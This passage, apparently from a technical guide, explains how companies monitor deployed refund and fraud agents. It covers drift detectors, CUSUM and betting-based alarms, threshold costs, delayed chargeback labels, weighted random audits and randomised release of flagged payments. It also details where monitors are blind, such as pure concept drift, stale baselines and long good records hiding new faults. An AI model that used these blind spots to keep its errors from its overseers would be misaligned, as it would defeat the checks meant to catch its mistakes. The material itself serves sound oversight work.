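Embeddings can also miss a change in the mix of familiar cases. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as topics for a news article. When they made some topics 10 or 100 times as common as others, detectors that used embeddings or the model's confidence missed the change. Comparing how often the model gave each answer in windows of 50 with the usual counts caught 95–99% of these shifts.

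Counting answers also takes little work, but fraud is too rare for counts over 50 payments to show a change. The fraud agent flags an average of 0.58 payments in every 50, and would flag 0.66 if fraud doubled. The company would need to count over a whole day to see the difference.

There is less evidence on images. Eck and colleagues note that image data often need reducing to fewer dimensions before monitoring, which an embedding does, but their experiments used only sales data. An embedding would probably detect a shift from photographs to screenshots. It is less likely to separate a real photograph of a smashed vase from a generated one, since both show a smashed vase. Simple fields may help more, such as the file type, whether the metadata lists a camera, and whether another customer has already sent the same picture.

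### Input drift and bad decisions

All these measures compare new cases with earlier ones, so they don't show whether a decision was correct. An earlier version of Saeed and colleagues' system treated distance from the reference data as a sign that the model was likely to be wrong. That held for some changes, such as a much longer list of options, but failed for others. The model handled some unfamiliar requests easily, and it answered some familiar-looking questions wrongly with high confidence. They now use distance only to decide how cautious the model should be.

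Solozobov tested the opposite case, in which decisions get worse but the inputs stay the same, on 1.37 million loans that the lending platform Lending Club made over 11 years. Altering the borrowers' characteristics raised the PSI of the inputs by up to 1.84 and that of the scores by up to 0.92. Solozobov then changed only which borrowers defaulted, which is pure concept drift. All four monitors, including those for the model's confidence, gave exactly the same readings as before. None of them uses outcomes, so they could not have detected the change at any threshold. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, make the same point about the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

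Suppose 100 of the refund agent's daily requests used to come with genuine photographs of damage and now come with generated ones. If the reasons, amounts and message lengths stay the same, PSI stays at zero. If the agent approves all 100, the company loses $4,000 a day.

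## Setting alarms that are checked every day

Audits of individual decisions could catch the refunds paid on generated photographs. Suppose staff check 100 randomly chosen approvals every day and get correct findings the same day. Normally about two approvals are wrong. If staff find five one day, either the agent has become worse or the sample was unlucky, and the company has to make that judgement every morning.

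### How false alarms accumulate

A test with a 5% error rate gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 20. If someone runs it daily and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 quiet days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Bands of three standard errors are much stricter, but checking 20 measures against them every day still gives about 1.6 false alarms a month.

The error rates given for published tests often apply to a single check. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at American Express that compares a batch of recent cases with reference data at a 5% significance level. A company that ran such a test on fresh data every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift.

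Rechecking a growing dataset has the same effect. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams of yes/no outcomes with a true rate of 60% and calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that error rate when they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

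One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks, for example half to the first, a quarter to the second and so on. The total never exceeds 5%, but by the tenth check the significance level is only 0.005%, and the test can hardly detect anything.

Most alarms that run indefinitely will eventually sound by chance, so it is more useful to set how often false alarms occur and then make the detection delay as short as possible. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) defines this delay for the worst case, in which the data just before the change were as reassuring as possible.

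### CUSUM, step by step

The standard method for detecting small, persistent changes is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician Ewan Page published in 1954. The company first decides what change it wants to catch, in this case a rise in wrong approvals from an average of two per 100 audited to four.

Each day's result then gets a score, the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the result fits the changed average than the normal one. If the number of errors *x* follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, *x* errors are 2ˣ × e⁻² times as likely when the average is four as when it is two. Taking the logarithm gives

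score = *x* ln 2 − 2

Three or more errors give a positive score, and two or fewer a negative one. The company adds each day's score to a running sum, resets the sum to zero whenever it would fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold *h*. With *h* at 6.4, eight days might go like this:

| Day | Wrong approvals found | Score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.31 | 0 |
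| 2 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.61 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.16 | 3.09 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.77 | 3.86 |
| 7 | 5 | 1.47 | 5.33 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.47 | 6.79 (alarm) |

The reset keeps a long quiet period from building up credit that a later fault would have to use up first.

While the agent works normally, the average score is 2 ln 2 − 2, or −0.61, so the sum keeps returning to zero. After a doubling, the average score is 4 ln 2 − 2, or 0.77, and the sum reaches *h* in roughly *h*/0.77 days. This average is also the information that each day of audits provides about the change. The false-alarm interval is at least *e*ʰ days, so raising the threshold by 0.77 adds about a day of delay and more than doubles that minimum.

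Shin and colleagues note that if the company knows both averages, no other method with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) states that, for long intervals, the best possible delay grows in proportion to the logarithm of the interval divided by the information per observation. Here that ratio is *h*/0.77.

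#### Comparison with a daily cut-off

One simple rule is to investigate any day with seven or more errors. When errors average two a day, such days occur by chance about once in 221 days, which is the rule's false-alarm interval. If the average rises to four, they occur about once in nine days, so the average delay in detecting the rise is about nine days.

A simplified CUSUM does better on both measures. Dividing the score by ln 2 turns it into the number of errors minus 2.9, which staff can round to 3. They subtract 3 from each day's errors, keep a running sum that never goes below zero, and investigate when it reaches 6. An exact calculation gives this rule a false-alarm interval of about 410 days and a delay of 6.2 days.

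CUSUM also improves on the widened approval-rate band, which took about 130 days to detect 28 extra wrong refunds a day, at a cost of about $150,000. With the same false-alarm interval of 370 days, a pair of CUSUMs on the approval rate, one for rises and one for falls, would take about 24 days and cost $27,000. The pair needs no audits, but it assumes that one day's random variation doesn't carry over to the next.

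CUSUM can also work on much shorter time scales. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses it during an agent's run, adding up how surprising the agent's signals are compared with those from healthy runs.

### Choosing the threshold from costs

The threshold should depend on what false alarms and delay cost. Let *C* be the cost of a false alarm, *r* the chance per day that the change occurs, and *L* the extra loss per day until someone notices it. The average cost per day is then at most about

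*C* × *e*⁻ʰ + *r* × *L* × *h*/0.77

The first term is the cost of false alarms, which falls as *h* rises, and the second is the cost of delay, which grows. The total is lowest where an increase in *h* adds as much to one as it takes off the other:

*h* = ln(*C* × 0.77/(*r* × *L*))

Suppose a false alarm costs $5,000, and a doubling happens about once every 180 days and costs $1,120 a day (28 refunds of $40). Then *h* is 6.4, the delay is about 8 days, and the false-alarm interval is at least 620 days.

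#### How far the guesses matter

The input *r* is the least certain of the three, because a new agent has almost no history of faults. *C* should include the staff time spent on an investigation, which is easy to measure, but also the refunds delayed in the meantime and the harm done if staff start to distrust the alarm, both of which have to be guessed. *L* depends on the size of the change the company chose to look for, and the real change may be larger or smaller.

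Fortunately the inputs affect the threshold only through a logarithm:

| Inputs | Threshold *h* | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| False alarm costs $500 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| False alarm costs $50,000 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| A doubling every 30 days | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| A doubling every two years | 7.8 | 10.1 |
| Loss of $11,200 a day | 4.1 | 5.3 |

A tenfold error in the cost of a false alarm changes the delay by three days. If the threshold is 1 too high or too low, the total cost in the formula rises by only 5–10%.

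The formula does set the threshold somewhat too high, because *e*ʰ is only a lower bound on the false-alarm interval. The sum usually jumps past the threshold rather than landing on it, and the true interval is several times longer. Exact calculations for the simplified rule, with the same three inputs, show where the lowest cost lies:

| Rule | False-alarm interval | Delay | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
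| Seven or more errors in a day | 221 days | 9.0 days | $28,800 |
| Running sum reaches 5 | 190 days | 5.2 days | $21,500 |
| Running sum reaches 6 | 410 days | 6.2 days | $18,500 |
| Running sum reaches 7 | 890 days | 7.2 days | $18,400 |
| Running sum reaches 8 | 1,900 days | 8.2 days | $19,500 |

Any threshold from 6 to 8 is a reasonable choice, and all of them cost about a third less than the plain rule.

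Auditing 200 cases a day would double the information and cut the delay from 8.3 days to 4.6. That would save about $10,000 a year, or 27 cents for each extra audit. A human review costs $5 in the earlier example, so a company would need another reason to audit that many cases.

#### Where CUSUM can go wrong

The baseline matters more than the costs. Four weeks of audits, or 2,800 approvals, would typically leave the normal average uncertain by about half an error per 100 approvals in either direction. If the agent's true average is 2.5 errors per 100 instead of 2, the time between false alarms at a threshold of 6.4 falls from several years to roughly six months, less than the 620 days the formula gives.

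Smaller changes also take longer to detect. If errors rise only from two to three a day, the average score is 0.08 and the alarm takes roughly a month. If they rise to eight a day, it takes two or three days. A company that wants to catch both can run two sums, one tuned to small changes and one to large, with slightly higher thresholds because either sum can raise a false alarm.

The Poisson calculation assumes that days are independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that, for streams of model interactions, it may be more relevant to look for a change in how new outcomes depend on past ones. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) includes a detector for the simple case where each outcome has two possible values and depends on the one before. This case could describe an agent that tends to repeat the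 previous day's mistake.

### EWMA, DDM and ADWIN

Monitoring software often offers other detectors, such as the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA). It combines today's value with the previous average, for instance with weights of 20% and 80%, so that old data gradually fade. With those weights, the EWMA of daily audit errors has a standard deviation of 0.47, a third of the daily count's. A limit three standard deviations above the normal average of two is therefore 3.4 errors. If the true average doubled to four, the EWMA would typically cross the limit on the sixth day. Like CUSUM, the EWMA is good at catching small, lasting changes, and staff may find it easier to read because it stays in the original units.

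DDM, the drift detection method, tracks the error rate over all cases since it last restarted. It records the lowest rate reached, gives a warning when the current rate is about two standard errors above that, and signals drift at three. A long quiet period dilutes new errors, which delays detection. With 100 audits a day, a doubling of the error rate would take about 9 days to detect after 10 quiet days and about 16 days after 100.

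ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent data and repeatedly tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance is likely to explain, it signals a change and drops the older part. The user doesn't have to choose a window length or the size of the change in advance.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten drift detectors with default settings on 16 data streams. ADWIN found the most changes and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. DDM was slower and gave fewer false alarms. No detector was best on every measure, and all did worse on gradual changes than on sudden ones.

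They also showed that a detector's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the model it monitors. On one simulated stream, DDM raised a false alarm about once every 238,000 cases when it monitored a simple statistical classifier, and about once every 1,400 when it monitored a decision tree. A false-alarm rate from someone else's benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a refund agent. The default settings are also unrelated to what an alarm costs the company.

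### Tests that stay valid however often someone looks

CUSUM's guarantee in the audit example depends on a model of the data. Over the past decade, statisticians have developed tests that need much weaker assumptions and remain valid no matter how often you check the data.

Many tests designed for daily checking treat testing as a bet. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent's error rate is 2% or less. The gambler's balance doubles with each wrong approval and shrinks by about 2% with each correct one. At an error rate of 2%, these gains and losses cancel on average. If the claim is true, the chance of the balance ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, no matter how long the game lasts or how often someone checks. The balance is called an e-value, and a large one is evidence against the claim.

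Shin and colleagues use such bets to detect changes. One version restarts the balance at $1 whenever it drops below that. For yes/no audit results, this is almost exactly the CUSUM described above. The running sum is the logarithm of the balance, and the alarm goes off when the balance reaches about $620. CUSUM's guarantee therefore holds even without the Poisson model, as long as the chance of an error, given everything seen so far, never exceeds 2% while the agent is healthy.

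The guarantee makes detection slower because the threshold has to cover every kind of data that satisfies the condition. A company that wants a guaranteed interval of 410 days needs an *h* of 6.0, which gives a delay of about 8 days. The simplified CUSUM achieved the same interval with a delay of 6.2 days, but only if the errors are Poisson. If nobody has checked that they are, it seems reasonable to accept about two more days of delay, which costs about $2,000 per fault.

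The method also works for numerical measures that have a minimum and a maximum. Shin and colleagues applied it to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's winning and losing margins, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. With a guaranteed false-alarm interval of 1,000 games, it detected the team's improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. The method would also suit refund amounts, since a fixed limit gives them a known maximum.

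#### Alarms for harmful changes only

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence, a range for the true error rate that narrows as data arrive and has, say, a 95% chance of containing that rate throughout monitoring. The alarm sounds when the bottom of the range exceeds the baseline error rate plus a tolerance and an allowance for uncertainty in the baseline. Changes that raise the error rate by less than the tolerance, or not at all, should rarely set it off.

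They tested it on a model that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Blurring the images or drawing zigzags over them visibly changed the inputs but didn't consistently trigger the alarm. Shifting the digits within the frame did, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the three changes. The method needs true outcomes, but they can arrive late and in batches.

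When conditions keep changing, the confidence sequence tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a new fault. Suppose the refund agent has an error rate of 2% for 100 days and 4% after that, and the tolerance is one percentage point. The average does not reach 3% until day 200.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same running average but needs fewer true outcomes. Another model, which can be a language model, labels a large number of cases, and a small sample with true labels corrects its bias. The estimate varies less, so the alarm can sound earlier with a similar guarantee. Better labels don't remove the delay caused by averaging over all cases since the start.

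Podkopaev and Ramdas get around this by starting a new test at each step and raising an alarm when any test detects a change. The false-alarm interval is then at least one divided by the error rate of a single test. With a new test every day, a 5% error rate guarantees only 20 days between false alarms. To guarantee 620 days, each test needs an error rate of 0.16%. The delay in detecting a change still depends on its size. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for a related method, the delay depends inversely on how much the change raises the average loss.

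#### Alarms for any change

A conformal martingale is instead a bet that new cases don't resemble earlier ones. It ranks each new case by how unusual it is compared with earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and no betting strategy should make money. The balance grows if unusual cases become common.

Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such an alarm also reacts to harmless changes, and that its sensitivity depends heavily on how the company measures "unusual". *WATCH* (2025) partly addresses the first objection by giving earlier cases different weights, so the test adapts to mild shifts and sounds an alarm for severe ones.

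*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes a monitor that learns what to look for. Before each new text or image arrives, the monitor uses past ones to guess how the stream has changed, then bets on that guess. In one version, a language model proposes the guesses in words, so an alarm comes with a description of the suspected change. A monitor for refund messages might detect that customers had begun claiming they had already been promised refunds, even if nobody had thought to count such claims.

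On three real data sets, including notes from an AI system that writes up doctors' appointments, these adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones with the same false-alarm interval. They compare new cases with a reference sample, and a sample of as few as 30 examples kept false alarms under control. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than that of Shin and colleagues because it holds only in the limit of a large reference sample, and it assumes that cases are independent.

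#### A direct comparison

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured what these guarantees are worth in a setting close to agent monitoring. Many companies use a language model to grade another model's answers, and the grades can shift when the supplier updates the grader. Li had a grader repeatedly score 200 items that people had already scored, and then replaced it with a newer version that was slightly more lenient. Three alarms watched the gap between its scores and the human ones, on two data sets with 60 simulated streams each:

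| Alarm | Quiet streams with a false alarm | New grader detected |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test on a rolling window, repeated at every observation | 75% and 67% | Unreliable, since some alarms came before the change |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8% and 3% | 8% and 40% |
| Betting test | 3% and 3% | 97% and 83% |

The repeated 5% test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, was useless. The betting test kept false alarms within its 10% limit without tuning, while Li had to tune the Page–Hinkley threshold on 60 other quiet streams. But the betting test was slow, typically needing about 500 more items after the switch to detect the small change in leniency.

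Li tried only one way of tuning Page–Hinkley, so the result doesn't show that CUSUM is generally weak. When labels are yes/no and the size of the change is known, CUSUM and the betting test are nearly the same. The betting test probably did better here because it adjusted its bets to the data, which matters when the size of the change isn't known in advance.

### Should the threshold change over time?

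All the alarms so far use a fixed threshold. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* that a threshold that varies over time is better, and they offer a proof and an algorithm.

The proof divides a stream of data into segments with one change each and picks the threshold that would have worked best in each segment. This combination does at least as well as any single threshold. That result is true but uninformative, because a varying threshold can stay constant, so the best varying threshold can't be worse than the best constant one. The proof also chooses each threshold with hindsight and doesn't show how a company could find it in advance. It also doesn't account for how retraining in one segment affects the model's accuracy in the next.

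The algorithm has to adjust the threshold without hindsight, so when an alarm sounds, it briefly runs three versions of the model side by side: one retrained slightly earlier, one retrained now, and one not retrained. It lowers the threshold if the early version is the most accurate and raises it if the unchanged version is.

In the most striking example, predicting flight delays, alarms fell from 36 to three and accuracy rose from 48.6% to 58.3%. But the original accuracy was worse than tossing a coin, so the fixed threshold was a poor one. Lu and colleagues took the fixed thresholds from the papers that introduced each detector and didn't search for the best ones. The experiments therefore show that adjusting a default setting usually helps, which is a weaker claim than the one in the proof. With another detector on the same flight data, though, accuracy fell from 55.6% to 52.2%.

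Their goal also differs from a refund company's. They want the highest accuracy from a model that retrains after every alarm, and they assume that true outcomes arrive promptly. A refund company wants to limit losses and investigations, and its alarm goes to a person who may decide to change nothing. Their argument that catching every change is not always worthwhile still applies to a refund company. At $1,120 a day, a fault that goes away on its own within four days costs less than a $5,000 investigation.

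A better reason to vary the threshold is that some inputs to the cost formula change on dates the company knows. Suppose the chance of a doubling rises from one in 180 a day to one in 30 for the two weeks after a supplier's update. The best threshold for those weeks falls from 6.4 to 4.6, which shortens the delay from about 8 days to 6 but raises the expected number of false alarms over the two weeks from about 0.02 to at most about 0.14. On a busy day with 3,000 requests, the daily loss from a doubling is 50% higher, but that lowers the best threshold by only 0.4, which is hardly worth the trouble.

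## Monitoring when the true outcome arrives late or never

A CUSUM on audited errors can react within days because staff learn the audit findings the same day. Most other labels take weeks or months, and the agent's own decision can prevent a label from ever arriving.

### Where labels come from

Chargebacks are the main source of labels for missed fraud. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how long chargebacks took to arrive for payments handled by the payment company Ant International in April and May 2026. Of the fraud chargebacks that had arrived by late October, 64% came within 30 days of the payment, 85% within 60, 94% within 90 and 99% within 120. These shares are slightly too high because they leave out any chargeback that arrived later. According to the payment processor Adyen, cardholders generally have 120 days to dispute a payment, but Visa and Mastercard sometimes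 allow 540, for example when the cardholder ordered something for later delivery.

Complaints can arrive much sooner. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system Pix, uses reporting delays based on central-bank figures. In the simulation, 35% of victims report the fraud after a median of 20 minutes and the rest after a median of five days. But a complaint still has to be confirmed before it can serve as a label. In the figures behind the simulator, customers contested 0.030% of payments, and fewer than one in five of those claims succeeded.

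A US bank that sends monthly statements might not learn the outcome of a debit-card purchase until six months after it happened, because both the customer's report and the bank's investigation can take months. For debit cards and other electronic transfers, rules on the website of the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, give customers 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report an error on it. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate, or 20 for a new account. If it needs longer, it must generally give the customer a provisional credit, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* explains. Wipfli's *Regulation E error resolution misconceptions and common errors* gives the outer limit as 45 days, or 90 for point-of-sale purchases.

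Audits are the only source whose speed the company controls, and the only one that covers decisions nobody complains about.

### Why recent decisions look better than they are

A cohort is the set of cases decided in the same period. Its maturity is the share of its eventual labels that have already arrived.

The fraud agent misses 40 frauds a day, or 200 in five days. If 45% of chargebacks arrive within 20 days, the company will have seen only about 90 of the 200 by then. A dashboard that compared these five days with an older five-day period whose chargebacks had all arrived would show missed fraud falling by more than half. Even if the agent had started to miss 80 frauds a day, the count after 20 days would be about 180, still below the older period's 200.

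The correction is to divide the count by the maturity:

expected total = labels so far / maturity = 90/0.45 = 200

The company estimates the cohort's maturity from older cohorts that are nearly complete. Chance makes the estimated total uncertain by about 16 in either direction. A wrong maturity figure can cause a larger error. If customers had begun to report fraud faster and the cohort was actually 55% mature, the total would be only 164.

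Ant International's figures were fairly steady, with 65% of April's chargebacks and 63% of May's arriving within 30 days. Using April's figure to correct May's count would have given an estimate about 4% too low. The correction may work less well during an attack that uses small payments, because customers may take longer to notice them. It is also imprecise for very young cohorts. When only 5% of a cohort's chargebacks have arrived, the company would have about ten, each counting as 20, and the estimate of 200 would be uncertain by about 60.

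Late labels can also make an agent look worse than it is, because flagged cases count as false alarms until someone confirms them. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a detector flagged 385 accounts that had no fraud label then. About 15 months later, a review of 20 of these accounts, chosen at random, found that the platform had closed all 20, with case notes that pointed to payment fraud. If closure is a fair sign of fraud, this result is good evidence that at least 86% of the 385 were fraudulent.

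### Outcomes that the decision hides

Waiting won't reveal whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, because a blocked payment can't lead to a chargeback. Thieves won't complain about a block, and many honest customers will just use another card.

*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) examines what happens when a company counts every blocked payment as fraud and trains its next model on those labels. For the fraud agent, this would label 1,198 payments a day as fraud, made up of the 1,158 it blocked and the 40 frauds it missed. Of these, 998 (83%) would be honest. The company would calculate a precision of 100% and a recall of 97%, when the true figures are 14% and 80%.

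Another substitute is to judge blocked payments by similar ones that went through. In Coinbase's system, Tan and colleagues used payments at risk level 3, which the agent normally approves, to decide which level 4 payments it could safely stop blocking. They tested this on old payments, so they could compare the results with those from the true labels. Both approaches led to releasing the same kind of payment, though the substitute led to slightly more releases. Compared with a conventional model, recall was 12.3 percentage points higher with the substitute and 15.0 points higher with the true labels. The method assumes that payments on either side of the threshold behave alike, and it can't determine whether any particular blocked payment was fraudulent.

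The refund agent's hidden errors are mostly mistaken approvals. An audit can show that the agent skipped a check or misread the policy, but it may not reveal that the customer lied. If a customer claims a refund for a smashed vase using an AI-generated photograph, the auditor sees the same photograph the agent saw. To detect the lie, the auditor needs new evidence, such as the courier's delivery record or the vase itself. If auditors catch only half of the undeserved refunds, a measured error rate of 2% means a true rate of 4%.

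### Auditing at random

To estimate an error rate *p* to within *d* with 95% confidence, the company needs to audit about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

randomly chosen cases. For an error rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.0196/0.0001, or about 750 cases. At 100 audits a day it takes eight days, and at $5 each it costs about $3,750. Halving the margin takes four times as many audits.

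*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that always investigating the claims a model rates as most likely to be fraudulent can leave its estimates wrong however long the company continues. If the model wrongly rates a type of claim as safe, nobody checks those claims, so the error goes uncorrected. Staff may still prefer to check only the most suspicious cases, since those audits find more errors. The paper suggests choosing claims at random but giving suspicious ones a higher chance of selection.

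The company can correct for unequal chances by giving each audited case a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose 200 of the refund agent's 1,400 daily approvals go to customers with several earlier refunds. Staff audit one in four of these and one in 24 of the rest, or 50 of each a day. After ten days they have these results:

| Approvals | Audited | Wrong | Weight | Estimated wrong refunds |
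|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with several earlier refunds | 500 | 40 | 4 | 160 |
| Other customers | 500 | 5 | 24 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 45 | | 280 |

The estimate is 280 wrong refunds out of 14,000, or 2%. Without the weights, 45 errors in 1,000 audits would suggest 4.5%.

Large weights make an estimate unstable, because one more error among the other customers would add 24 to the total. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that estimates its missed violations in this way. The system caps extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it slightly.

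Random audits are much less useful for the payments the fraud agent lets through. Only about one in 2,500 is fraudulent, so 750 audits would usually find none. Chargebacks are slower but cover every payment, and the company can reserve its audits for payments with high risk scores.

#### How many audits, and how old

Audits take up the staff time that automation was meant to save. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated this trade-off on public data about online payments. A system could approve payments below a given risk score only if random audits showed, with high confidence, that no more than 2% of them were fraudulent. People reviewed the rest. With labels arriving three days late, the total human workload was lowest when staff audited 10% of payments:

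| Payments audited at random | Payments that people reviewed in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At 5%, there was often too little evidence to approve payments automatically, and above 10% the audits themselves added more work than they saved.

Audit results also go out of date. Deng adds an allowance to the measured error rate for how much it might have risen since the audited payments. The company has to choose this allowance itself, because the audits can't show what has happened since. On one simulated day, 6,643 audits with an average age of 15 days had found 85 errors, or 1.3%. The upper confidence limit was 1.91%, just 0.09 percentage points below the 2% limit, so an allowance of more than about 0.006 points a day would have made the approval fail. When Deng allowed for a rise of 0.05 points a day, the share of payments the system could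 handle automatically fell from 84% to 5%.

### Releasing a few flagged payments at random

The company can learn what would have happened to blocked payments by letting a small random share of them through, as the payment company Stripe has done. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* explains that this lets a company evaluate its current model correctly and gives it unbiased data for training the next one.

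The fraud agent flags 1,158 payments a day, so releasing 1% gives about 12 cases a day, each representing 100 flagged payments. In 30 days the company releases about 347 payments, of which about 48 turn out to be fraudulent, so it estimates that the agent flagged 4,800 frauds that month. The company learns from chargebacks that the agent missed another 1,200, so its estimated recall is 4,800/6,000, or 80%. The 95% range is about 74% to 84%. Labels for released payments take as long to arrive as any others, so the company must either wait for them or adjust the estimate for those still missing.

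These releases let through about 1.6 extra frauds a day, on top of the 40 that the agent already misses. At an average of $100 per fraud, they cost about $58,000 a year. The company can reduce this cost by varying the chance of release by risk level, for example 2% for payments at level 4 and 0.2% at level 5, with weights of 50 and 500. It then learns most about borderline payments, where it is most likely to move the threshold.

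#### Objections

Releasing a suspicious payment exposes a customer to a theft that the company could have stopped. But about six in seven flagged payments are legitimate, so most releases spare a customer a wrongful block. The company also needs these releases to tell whether its blocks are becoming less accurate. These reasons are persuasive only if the company repays victims at once, without waiting for them to complain. If a merchant would bear the loss, the company should have the merchant's agreement or pay for the loss itself.

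The law may also forbid releasing a payment. A company can't experiment with payments to people under sanctions, and a bank that suspects money laundering may be legally barred from letting the payment through. The company should exclude these payments from the experiment, along with payments on cards that customers have reported stolen. Excluded payments have no chance of selection, so the estimate doesn't cover them.

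Even in the remaining cases, a victim's lawyer could point out that the company's own system had flagged the payment. A written plan, approved in advance with a limit on total losses, would help show that the release was a controlled test rather than negligence. The protection this gives depends on the country and the contract, so the company needs legal advice before the test starts.

Thieves might also exploit the releases. Someone who makes 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of release, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The company can make one random draw per card instead of per payment, so that repeated attempts on the same card don't improve the odds.

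A gentler alternative is to ask customers to confirm flagged payments with a one-time code. This prevents most of the loss, but the labels are less reliable because some honest customers give up and a thief who controls the victim's phone can pass the check.

### Estimating performance without labels

Some methods try to fill the gap before any labels arrive. Each relies on an assumption that the company can't check without labels:

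| Method | What it uses | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based estimation | The model's own fraud probabilities | The probabilities are still accurate |
| Proxy indicators | Signals such as scores, overrides and early complaints | The signals still move with the error rate |
| American Express's process control | Distances between batches of inputs | Harmful changes also alter the inputs |

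Confidence-based estimation adds up probabilities. If a model's probabilities for the payments it let through on one day sum to 40, it has probably missed about 40 frauds. Now suppose that thieves discover a type of payment to which the model gives a fraud probability of only 0.02%, and they make 100 such payments a day. The estimate rises by 0.02 frauds and the true number by 100. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, notes that under concept drift these estimates usually make performance look better than it is. (An agent that gives only risk levels needs an extra step, in which the company uses past outcomes to turn each level into a probability.)

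The method from American Express, by Tan and colleagues there, applies statistical process control to the inputs. It works as follows:

1. Divide the model's training data, a later reference set and the new data into equal numbers of batches.
2. Measure the distance from each training batch to a reference batch, and from the same training batch to a new batch.
3. Test whether the two distances differ on average. If they do, the inputs have drifted.

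The kinds of drift the company can detect depend on how it measures distance. In simulations with 100 features, the Kullback–Leibler divergence almost always detected that the features had become correlated, but it missed more than 90% of small shifts in their averages. Separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on each feature usually detected the small shifts but missed the correlation. A classifier that combined several measures, trained on earlier cases with known answers, was right 71% of the time, compared with 58% for the best single measure. The method assumes that drift is sudden and that batches are independent, and the paper tested it only on artificial data.

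### Two tests on fraud and credit data

Solozobov published two studies in April 2026 that tested label-free monitoring on real records with artificial changes. The first used 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent, divided into six 30-day periods. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first period and monitored its scores, inputs and uncertainty in the other five. The study then compared the readings with those from the unaltered data:

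| What Solozobov changed | Periods in which the monitors reacted |
|---|---|
| Inputs only | 5 of 5 |
| Inputs and outcomes | 5 of 5 |
| Outcomes only | 0 of 5 |

In the last test, Solozobov relabelled more and more frauds as honest until the recorded fraud rate reached 0.2%. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.16 to 0.01, but the monitors' readings didn't change. The two perfect results are less impressive than they look because the changes to the inputs were large and a live system has no unaltered copy of the same period for comparison.

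The study also combines the monitors with the age and completeness of the labels into a single score of how far the company can rely on its evidence. In a simulation without any drift, this score fell below its minimum after about 32 days, largely because the formula lowers the freshness of evidence by about 2% every day. Staff can therefore treat a low score as a reminder that labels are overdue, but not as evidence that the model has become worse.

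The second study, on Lending Club's loans, showed the opposite weakness. Solozobov trained a model on loans from 2008 and monitored it until 2018. Even without artificial changes, the combined alarm reached its highest level, "critical", in 2011 and stayed there. The share of borrowers who defaulted rose from 13% in 2009 to 25% in 2018, so the alarm may have been justified. But from 2012 all four monitors had triggered, and further changes in the borrowers could not raise the alarm any higher. The individual readings still responded to such changes, so a company that monitors a model for years should keep them visible and renew the baseline when it retrains the model.

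### Why unlabelled inputs can't reveal pure concept drift

Solozobov's monitors failed to detect the changed outcomes because no monitor that uses only inputs can detect pure concept drift. Such a monitor calculates some function *T(x)* of the inputs, and how often *T* takes each value depends only on the mix of inputs, *p(x)*. Pure concept drift leaves *p(x)* unchanged, so *T* behaves exactly as before, whatever function the company chooses. Monitoring the agent's decisions and stated confidence doesn't help, because the agent also derives them from *x*.

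Deng proves a similar result for delayed labels. Without an assumption about how outcomes can change, the same evidence could mean that all the automated decisions now awaiting labels are right or that all are wrong. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm can settle which.

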